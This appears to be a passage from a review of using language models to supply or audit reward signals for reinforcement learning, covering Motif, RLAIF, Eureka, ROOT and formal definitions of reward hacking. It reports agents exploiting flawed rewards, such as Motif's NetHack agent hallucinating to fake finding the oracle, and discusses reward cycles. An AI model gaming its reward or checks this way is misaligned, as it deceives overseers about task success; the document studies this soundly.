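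The hardest of the three test tasks was a negotiation in which the agent and a partner divide up books, hats and balls. The researchers wanted the agent to negotiate in a given style, such as "stubborn", which meant repeating the same proposal. They wrote an exact rule for each style but used it only to check results, and gave GPT-3 three examples with short explanations. GPT-3's judgments were 90 percent accurate on average. A small supervised learner trained on the same three examples was 50 percent accurate, and would have needed hundreds more to match GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments negotiated in the right style 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for agents trained on the supervised learner's reward and 84 percent for agents trained on the exact rule.

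Much of GPT-3's advantage came from the explanations. In a simpler game, where a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money, ten examples without explanations were enough for both learners. With only one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if the example included an explanation, but its accuracy dropped by about 32 percent on average if the explanation was left out. Being able to use explanations is a gain over the evaluative feedback that people give when teaching robots, because a button press can't convey an explanation.

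However, three examples are very few for a supervised learner, and it couldn't use the explanations. In the test with real users, ten people chose a negotiating style, picked and explained three examples, and rated how well two agents matched the style. They gave the agent trained on their examples 3.72 out of 5, and they gave 1.56 to the other agent, which the researchers had trained to do the opposite. So the users' examples did steer the agent, but the study didn't test whether GPT-3's verdicts were as good as the users' own would have been.

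Direct scoring also requires calling the model for every judgement during training. The researchers couldn't afford this in the two simpler games, so they collected GPT-3's answers in advance and reused them. Models have become much cheaper since, and the study of simulated highway driving uses one for every decision. But a faster method is still better for an agent that needs a billion steps of practice.

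### Having the model compare, then training a reward model

Motif, the system that Klissarov and colleagues built, queries the language model only before the agent starts to learn. They tested it on NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20 percent of screens.

The method has four steps:

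1. An existing agent plays the game, and the researchers collect its screens and messages.
2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, receives two messages at a time. It summarises what it knows about NetHack, analyses the messages, and picks the better one or neither.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices through the same Bradley–Terry formula that researchers use for human preferences. "Neither" counts as half a vote for each message.
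4. A new agent learns from the reward model's output, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

Before the last step, the researchers adjusted the learned reward. They set it to zero for messages below a threshold, to filter out noise from mistaken choices, and divided the rest by a count:

$$r(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{k}}$$

Here $r_\phi(m)$ is the reward model's score for message m, N(m) is the number of times m has appeared in the current episode, and k is a fixed exponent. With k = 1, the tenth occurrence of "The door opens." in an episode gets a tenth of the reward that the first got.

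Dividing by the count matters because the reward model gave some of its highest scores to messages about opening doors. Opening a door achieves nothing in itself, but it usually leads somewhere new. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to the anticipatory rewards that human teachers give, such as the praise Sophie's teachers gave for an empty bowl. A language model therefore reproduces one of the patterns that caused trouble with human feedback, and an agent that could repeatedly open and close a door for full reward would have found a positive cycle. Dividing by the count steadily reduces the reward from such a loop.

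An agent trained only on Motif's reward, which didn't include the game's score, scored higher than both an agent trained on the score and one that also got a bonus for novelty. It also killed more monsters and survived longer, whereas the score-trained agent rushed down into levels it was too weak for. Training on both Motif's reward and the score raised the score further. A single sentence in the prompt could change what the agent pursued. Stating a preference for gold raised the gold it collected by 106 percent, and stating a preference for combat raised its kills by 150 percent.

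The combination failed on a task that rewards the agent only for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Motif's agent was recorded as succeeding in about 30 percent of attempts, while the baselines made no progress, but it almost never left the first level. It waited thousands of turns for a certain monster, killed it, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. It then stood peacefully beside another monster until that monster looked like the oracle, and the game's check counted the task as complete. The agent trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". The agent learned survival skills from Motif's reward and needed them to exploit a flaw in the task's reward. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

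Lee and colleagues compared a language model with human labellers on text, a comparison missing from Motif's experiments. Their labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. It read instructions much like those for human annotators, wrote out its reasoning about two candidate texts, and then gave each a probability of being the better one, such as 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. They then repeated the training with human labels, and human raters judged the resulting systems. The first two rows below give the share of comparisons in which raters preferred each system to the same small model before reinforcement learning. The last row gives the share of responses that raters considered harmless.

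| Task | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, responses judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference when they compared the two systems directly. The difference in harmlessness is significant. Both systems wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have raised their win rates. Correcting for length lowered those rates to 59 and 61 percent, which are still about equal.

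These results are the best direct evidence for replacement, although the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences they hadn't seen. On summaries, they chose the same text as the human annotator 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for reward models trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8 and 76.0 percent. Yet the final systems were about equally good. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model's accuracy is only a rough guide to its usefulness in training. Another possibility is that the reward models trained on human labels did better partly because they learned the habits of one group of annotators, which would help them predict that group's choices without leading to better summaries.

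They also tried dropping the reward model and asking PaLM 2 for a score from 1 to 10 during training. Instead of taking the single most likely score, they averaged all ten, weighted by probability:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5, which is a finer signal than a whole number. Training directly on this score also avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's texts and become less reliable as training changes the writing. In 60 percent of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from a model trained this way to summaries from one trained through a reward model, with a labeller of the same size. In helpful dialogue, the same model was both the labeller and the starting model, and raters still preferred the trained version to the starting one 66 percent of the time.

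*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. It adds that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

### Having the model write the reward

In a third approach, the language model writes the reward function once, as ordinary code, and the agent then trains without querying the model. The code runs fast, and a person can read it.

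Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, searches for a good reward function by trial and error. GPT-4 receives a one-sentence description of the task, along with the parts of the simulator's source code that define what the robot can sense and do. It writes 16 reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each one that runs. Eureka scores every trained agent with F, a measure of success that a person wrote beforehand. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a summary of how the value of each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. One search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so each task involved up to 400 reward functions.

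The summary of the terms matters because F measures only how well the agent did, not which part of the reward helped. When the researchers left the summary out, the average score on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Eureka was compared with the reward code that came with each benchmark, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The paper's headline result is that Eureka beat these experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot. That figure seems to include ties, because the detailed results put Eureka at or above the expert level on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 tasks with two robot hands, which is 24 of 29, or 83 percent. The generated rewards mostly had little in common with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively with them but performed much better.

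The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers used training settings that others had tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But they also used F both to select Eureka's rewards and to score the final result, which favored Eureka. An expert who could test 400 versions against F might also have improved. When GPT-4 started from an expert's reward instead of from scratch, it did better than either Eureka or the expert alone on every task tested. Ma and colleagues infer that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at building a reward from them.

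*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward code without such a search. The prompt contains an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a compact description of the robot and objects as Python classes, some useful functions, and sometimes a verified reward function for a similar task. The system runs the code and returns any errors to GPT-4 for correction, which cut the share of faulty code from 10 percent to almost none. After the agent trains, a user can watch a video of it and comment in plain language.

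On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot handles objects, the generated code matched or beat expert-written code in success rate and speed of learning. GPT-4's reward for opening a door did better than the expert's because it left out a final stage in which the robot steadies the door, which made the task easier to learn. Simulated robots also learned six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of 94 to 100 percent. The researchers themselves judged success from videos.

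User comments helped most where the instruction was ambiguous. A four-legged robot told to lie down lay on its back, and one sentence from the user fixed this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent when the first draft was based on a similar example. Comments helped less when the first draft was poor.

Eureka needs a measure of success, and Text2Reward needs a person to notice when the result is wrong. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) replaces both with a second model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reward code. After each agent has trained, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of it from several angles and describes how its movement differs from the request. The system keeps every attempt in a branching record, so it can return to an earlier reward when later changes make things worse. Before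 each new attempt, one instance of the language model proposes a change, another criticises it, and a third decides which earlier reward to build on.

The researchers compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward and three other methods, rerunning all five with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven walking and running tasks. A panel of three other video models rated how well each robot's movement matched the description. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the next best method averaged 3.56. On a canter, a three-beat gait, 70.5 percent of ROOT's strides had the right footfall pattern after an adjustment for falls, compared with 67.8 percent for Text2Reward and 0.8 percent for Eureka. Removing ROOT's record of earlier attempts lowered its average rating on three tasks from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video feedback as well lowered it to 1.84.

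Human raters were less impressed, preferring ROOT to the pooled alternatives in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons on the three behaviours they judged, even though the pool included methods that had barely learned the gait. The panel of models is also hard to trust on its own, because it gave one method 3.94 out of 5 for a trot that scored zero on the measured footfalls. Most of the comparisons are between model-written rewards, so they give little evidence of how ROOT would fare against an expert. The exception is a test on a real four-legged robot, where ROOT's trot had a steadier rhythm than that of a controller trained on a hand-engineered reward, over seven or eight trials each.

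### Measuring how close the agent is to the goal

The last approach needs no written judgement. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar embeddings. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

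The user writes a sentence describing the finished task, for example "The cabinet drawer is fully open". At regular intervals, the system takes the camera image and computes a progress score:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7 \,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{goal}) - 0.3 \,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

The first part rewards resemblance to the goal, and the second penalises resemblance to the start. Suppose the opening image has a similarity of 0.25 to the goal sentence and 1 to itself. Its score is 0.175 − 0.3 = −0.125. If the drawer is later half open and the similarities are 0.28 and 0.9, the score rises to 0.196 − 0.27 = −0.074, which indicates progress.

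The agent's extra reward consists of this score, or its change since the last measurement, plus a bonus that grows as the task nears completion:

$$w\,\sigma(\Phi)\,(1 + \max(0, \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}))$$

Here w sets the size of the bonus and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around a threshold. The bonus increases when the robot moves forward but stays positive when it moves back. The same structure rewarded the corridor robot for shuffling in front of the door. The paper doesn't report such a loop, but the formula doesn't rule one out.

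The researchers first tested whether CLIP's score tracks progress, using 24 images from six successful runs of five simulated tasks. The score rose in 13 of 18 steps from one stage to the next, and it was higher at the end than at the start in all six runs. Coin flips would get at least 13 of 18 steps right about one time in twenty. An alternative, in which a model describes each image in words and the system compares the description with the goal, got 12 of 18 steps right at best. It sometimes described a peg as partly inserted when the peg was still lying on the table. CLIP's main advantage is speed, at about 5 milliseconds per image compared with 2 seconds. CLIP does worst with small objects, such as a peg that covers only about 7 pixels of the image it receives.

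In training, Zhang and colleagues added this signal to a hand-crafted reward. In their main result, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster and more reliably than with the hand-crafted reward alone. This supports using the signal to supplement a hand-crafted reward. The name Reward-Zero refers to the absence of hand-crafted rewards, but the training experiments didn't test the signal without one.

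### What people still supply

None of these systems removes people entirely.

| Work | Model | Compared with | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Design with Language Models* | GPT-3 | Small supervised learner; exact rule | Description or explained examples; programs that convert episodes and answers |
| Klissarov and colleagues, Motif | Llama 2 | Game score; novelty bonus | Hints about good play; the score used to train the agent that gathered the data |
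| Lee and colleagues, RLAIF | PaLM 2 | Human labels | Rating instructions |
| Ma and colleagues, Eureka | GPT-4 | Expert-written reward code | Task sentence; measure of success |
| Xie and colleagues, Text2Reward | GPT-4 | Expert-written reward code | Instruction; description of robot and objects; sometimes comments on videos |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues, ROOT | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other model-written rewards | Description of the behaviour |
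| Zhang and colleagues, Reward-Zero | CLIP | Hand-crafted reward alone | Goal sentence; the hand-crafted reward |

Meta had already fine-tuned the version of Llama 2 that Motif uses on human preferences, so the model's choices between NetHack messages indirectly reflect some human feedback collected elsewhere. Only Lee and colleagues compare feedback from a model with feedback from people in otherwise similar training, and they do so on text. The robot experiments compare the model with expert programmers or other automatic methods, not with a teacher who watches the robot and presses a button.

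Supporters of replacement can accept all this and reply that defining success takes far less work than shaping every step towards it. Eureka's tasks with two robot hands support this, since the human-written measure of success is a single yes-or-no test of whether the hands have done the job. By contrast, one reward that GPT-4 wrote for turning an object in a robot hand has three terms, for the object's angle, the distance of the fingertips and the speed of rotation. Each term has its own weight, and further constants set how steeply it rises or falls. Without the model, a person would have to choose all these numbers and retrain the robot to test each change.

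A yes-or-no test is usually too sparse to train on, but it can still be a good way to judge a trained robot. Eureka therefore avoids part of the tradeoff between rewards that are well aligned and rewards that are easy to learn from. The person writes the test, which serves as the aligned reward, and uses it to check robots trained on the easier reward that the model writes. If GPT-4 writes a reward with a positive cycle, the robot goes round in circles and fails the test, and the search discards the code.

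This works only as well as the test does. A program can check whether a drawer is open more easily than whether a robot runs naturally. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, then showed 20 people the result beside the robot from the best automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot that had learned from the comments, although it ran a little slower. The automatic search had selected for speed, its measure of success, but people wanted a steadier runner.

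ROOT was designed for such cases, but it uses a video model to determine what counts as success, which removes the human check that made Eureka's search safe. In other fields, writing down the standard takes most of the effort. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues would keep trained human experts who follow strict written policies as the gold standard.

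## The case for combining human and model feedback

People get tired, respond late and fall for well-known fallacies. Language models don't tire, but they can give high scores to a robot that moves with the wrong gait. Supporters of combining human and model feedback argue that people and models make different mistakes, so each can catch errors that the other misses.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, turn this argument into a formula. Put the same questions to people and to a model. Let Ω be the share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong, and R the share that the model gets right and people get wrong. Someone who always knew which source to believe would beat the better of the two by

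$$\text{gain} = \min(\Omega, R)$$

Two sources that fail on the same questions have nothing to offer each other, however accurate they are. The overlap in their errors enters as a covariance C, which is positive when both fail together more often than chance predicts:

$$\Omega = P(\text{people right}) \times P(\text{model wrong}) - C$$

Shi and colleagues measured these quantities with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a chatbot is lying. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, people would be right where Sonnet was wrong on 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7 percent of questions. The measured figure was 12.7 percent, so C is 0.09. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would still raise accuracy to 78.0 percent.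 A second model would help less, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlate at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. The researchers chose tasks because they are hard for models, so combining the two would probably help less in everyday labelling.

Researchers have tried to achieve this gain in three ways: a model checks people's labels, people choose among rewards that a model writes, or a router sends each case to whichever source is more likely to be right.

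### A model audits people's labels

In one experiment, people read that Linda was an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. Most then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. That judgment can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Asking more people doesn't correct the error, since most of them err in the same direction.

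Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an LLM to find such answers and the rationality parameter β to discount them. (Nazir and Banerjee's bias-flagging method for simulated driving divides the work in the same way.) The LLM reads the question, two candidate answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets its own β:

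$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4.

Suppose an annotator picks the impossible answer about Linda, and the LLM puts D at 0.5. Then β = 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. Let d be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss gives the force with which this label pushes d upwards:

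$$\text{push} = \frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta d}}$$

If the reward model initially gives both answers the same score, d is 0 and the push is β/2, or 0.024. With the usual β of 1, the push would be 0.5, about 21 times as strong.

Suppose instead that three annotators pick the impossible answer, while a fourth picks the right one and gets D = 0.3, so β = 0.953. The three labels push the reward model toward the impossible answer with a combined force of 0.07, and the fourth pushes it toward the right answer with a force of 0.48, so the model learns to score the right answer higher. With β fixed at 1 for everyone, the impossible answer would win by 1.5 to 0.5. It would also win with β fixed at 0.1, because that weakens all four labels equally.

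D has to describe the answer rather than the question. A statistician who gets the Linda problem right gives unusually valuable feedback, and a method that discounts every answer to a tricky question would waste it. When Horter and colleagues let β depend on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

The researchers generated the labels for these experiments instead of collecting them from human annotators. They took questions with known answers from datasets designed to provoke cognitive biases, and made the labels favour the biased answer in a set proportion of cases. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral 7B. The table gives the share of right answers on 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases. Mistral got 42.4 percent right before this training.

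| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the LLM's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. On the smaller dataset, with three biased labels for each correct one, the method reached 49.2 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a fixed β. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

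The LLM auditor needed some help from people. On the larger dataset, its scores were in the wrong direction for some types of bias, and the researchers corrected this with 20 annotated examples of each type. Every question also had a right answer, which is rare in ordinary preference data.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested auditing on four ordinary preference datasets, with labels from both people and language models. GPT-4o scored both responses in each comparison and flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. Removing the flagged labels raised the trained model's average reward on three datasets but lowered it from 6.51 to 5.66 on the fourth. Reversing them lowered it on all four. A committee of six reward models worked best as the auditor, and removing the labels that a majority of them flagged raised the average reward on every dataset. However,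 a reward model also graded the results, and it may favor the same responses as the committee.

These results favour giving a suspicious label less weight, as a lower β does, rather than overruling it. They also suggest that relying on a single LLM to audit labels is risky.

People can audit the model in turn. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses 3,349 human labels to train a probe, a small predictor that uses an LLM judge's internal signals instead of its final verdict. On 590 test items, the probe raised accuracy from 70.0 to 75.3 percent, while retraining the whole judge on the same labels lowered it to 65.9 percent.

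### People choose among rewards that a model writes

Eureka, a search method in which GPT-4 writes reward code, needs a person to write a measure of success first. In-context preference learning, or *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), uses a person's preferences instead. ICPL has GPT-4 write six working reward functions and trains an agent on each. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the code for both, along with a record of how the terms of the good rewards changed during training, and writes six more reward functions.

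Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

The researchers first used a simulated teacher that always chose by the task's true score. They compared ICPL with three established methods that learn a reward model from comparisons, including PEBBLE. On the two easiest of nine robot tasks, all the methods tied. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three methods with 15,000. It also scored about as well as Eureka, which had access to the true score.

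Most of that advantage came from GPT-4. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs, GPT-4 scored 9.35 with the same number of reward functions and no feedback, already better than the 8.54 that the best rival reached with 15,000 comparisons. The teacher's choices raised the score to 12.04. For a robot hand, GPT-4 scored 9.48 without feedback and 13.23 with the choices, while the best rival scored 0.32.

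Feedback from real people raised scores less. Five volunteers worked on five of these tasks, and their choices raised the running robot's score to 11.14 and the hand's to 10.74. A humanoid robot scored 8.39, compared with 8.31 without feedback.

The volunteers were more useful when the task was to make a humanoid jump like a real human, for which there was no score to consult. GPT-4's rewards mostly produced a hop, with the robot lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. The robot left the ground, so the hop would have passed a simple test of jumping. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one GPT-4 had produced without feedback.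 They all judged the same pair of videos, so the vote doesn't measure how often the method would succeed.

A person in this role can reject a bad reward but can't supply one that GPT-4 never wrote, and Yu and colleagues report that results depend on how varied the first rewards are. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. Some behaviour is hard to judge by eye. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from a video whether it had obeyed.

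### Each case goes to the source likelier to be right

Routing has succeeded most clearly in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people and an AI system with a search engine to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority. Sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower went to people.

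There were 280 such sentences, 15 percent of the total. The system was right on 60.5 percent of them, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3 percent. Using the human vote for these sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7 percent for the system alone to 89.3 percent. People alone reached 80.6 percent. The researchers picked the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

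In robot learning, routing has mainly saved human labour. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model similar to CLIP to compare clips of a robot, and trains a reward model on the resulting labels. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise incorrect labels, so a label that fits the reward model's predictions poorly is suspect. The system accepts labels that fit well, reverses those that fit very poorly, and sends some of the ones in between to a person.

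On five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows, this method used 1,000 human labels to match PEBBLE's performance with 2,000. With feedback from the vision-language model alone, the robot almost never learned the task. A version in which people labelled random pairs did worse than the full method, but it also didn't filter out suspect labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of routing. *RLTHF* (2025) similarly uses a reward model's scores on text to find comparisons that an LLM is likely to get wrong.

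A system can also pass cases from a reward model trained on human preferences to an LLM. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this only when the reward model's output is uncertain, because the LLM handles unfamiliar inputs better but takes too much computation to use every time.

The gains nearly disappear across a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on questions about science, long documents and deception. Routing scored 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 49.9 percent for people. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect router could have improved on the model only slightly.

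Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since choosing perfectly between the people and the model would have added almost 13 points of accuracy. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better source alone.

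It is hard to design a router that correctly chooses between human and model feedback. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreement among the human raters predicts correctness less well, at 64 percent. The choice may be even harder for robot videos, because vision-language models are often overconfident when they compare behaviours, according to *DAPPER* (2025). If the router relies on stated confidence, it will never send the model's confident mistakes to a person.

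### When people and models make the same mistake

An auditor with the same bias as the annotators will miss their mistakes. Horter and colleagues found that auditing raised the trained model's accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the LLM recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time.

Horter and colleagues accept that language models absorb human biases, but they expect the models to recognise a bias more easily than they avoid it, because their training text includes descriptions of biases. They also cite evidence that a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and surpass it. Finally, they point out that even an LLM that guessed did no harm.

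That last reply is weaker than it looks, because accuracy with a fixed β was already 1.8 percent and a bad auditor could hardly lower it. The researchers also added random noise to the LLM's scores until it was right only 57 percent of the time, and the useful changes to β were still slightly larger on average than the harmful ones. But they didn't retrain the model with the noisy scores, and random noise is a poor substitute for a bias that the LLM and the annotators share. Annotated examples can reveal a shared bias, as they did for the types that the LLM scored backwards, but only if somebody knows the right answers.

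The opposite mistake is to treat an unusual preference as a bias. A passenger might want a self-driving car never to overtake. If the LLM attributes this to an irrational fear of loss and sets D at 0.5, it would take about 20 such passengers to balance one whose choices look normal. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational, and that a model many people will trust shouldn't inherit those errors.

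The reply works for the Linda problem, which probability theory settles. It doesn't work for the passenger, because no experiment establishes how much risk someone ought to accept. The formula doesn't separate the two cases either, since the LLM will produce a D for any comparison. (Whether feedback alone can ever reveal a bias is a separate problem.)

Estimates of noise in real datasets can also confuse disagreement with error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of the comparisons in a large human-labelled dataset as noisy, and 6 percent in one labelled by an LLM. The people may have made more mistakes, but different people also want different things, and a single LLM's labels can look less noisy just because they are consistent.

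Combining the two sources can even make them less distinct, if people adopt the model's mistakes. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, these raters were 20.6 percent accurate, compared with 36.7 percent for raters without help. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because the raters with help did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers didn't assign raters to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. ICPL largely avoids this danger, since its volunteers saw what each robot did but not GPT-4's assessment of it.

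Jain and colleagues found a similar solution for fact-checking. Raters relied too heavily on the AI system when they saw its verdict, reasons and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better on the sentences the system was unsure about, and the accuracy of the combined method rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. As raters improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

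## The case against trusting any proxy reward

Auditing labels, choosing among rewards and routing cases can all make a reward more accurate, but the most sceptical researchers doubt that accuracy is enough. An agent searches a huge number of behaviours for the one that scores highest, and a reward that is accurate for nearly all of them can still be wrong for that one. The outcome depends more on the reward's worst mistakes as the agent searches harder.

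Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply this argument to the three main ways of training language models with reward. A reward model trained on human preferences reduces many people's judgements, which vary with context, to a single number. AI feedback replaces those judgements with another model's approximation of them, including that model's blind spots. A checkable reward, such as a unit test for a program, does not account for how the model reached its result. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instability arises because the proxy is imperfect, whatever its source. If they are right, an agent taught by a language model instead of a person can still exploit mistakes in its reward, though the mistakes will be different.

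### A strict definition of reward hacking and a milder one

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

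This means the proxy ranks π above π′ although π′ has the higher expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that raises its expected proxy return cannot lower its expected true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because even though it ignores the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

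That holds only while the robot follows fixed rules. If it can also choose at random, the safe proxy becomes hackable. One policy always cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which is worth 1.5 to the owner but 0.5 under the proxy. The first policy scores higher under the proxy even though it is worth less to the owner.

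Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy reward is hackable. If the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order.

A proxy can't safely ignore any distinction that the true reward makes. This is easiest to see for an agent that can choose randomly between policies at the start of each run. Suppose the proxy scores policies A and B equally, but the true reward ranks A higher. Now change B so that once in a million runs it follows a policy with a higher proxy score. The proxy then ranks B higher, but the change is so small that the true reward still ranks A higher. If A and B already share the top proxy score, changing A so that it occasionally follows a policy with a lower proxy score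 has the same effect, as long as the change is small enough.

The result proves only that some pair of policies is misranked. Training may never find that pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition also counts harmless cases as hackable. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no dishwashing robot will find that policy. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

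*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict definition too restrictive and proposes one with a threshold. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the agent before training. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent worse off than that reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition as

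$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy under the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. This is closer to what most people mean by reward hacking, since an agent that merely falls short of perfection doesn't count.

### Eighty percent accurate and wrong about the winner

If ten policies have true values of 1 through 10, a proxy could rank the best nine in the right order but place the worst one above them all. It would order 36 of the 45 possible pairs correctly and get the nine that include the worst policy wrong, so its accuracy would be 80 percent. That is about as accurate as the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels for summaries. Yet an agent that fully optimises this proxy would choose the worst policy.

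A weaker optimiser does better. Suppose the proxy scores also run from 1 to 10, and the optimiser draws a few of the ten policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Policies drawn | Average proxy score of the one kept | Average true value of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 5.17 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

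Using the proxy to choose between two policies works better than choosing at random. With five or more policies, the agent would do better to ignore the proxy, even though the chosen policy's proxy score keeps rising as the number of policies grows.

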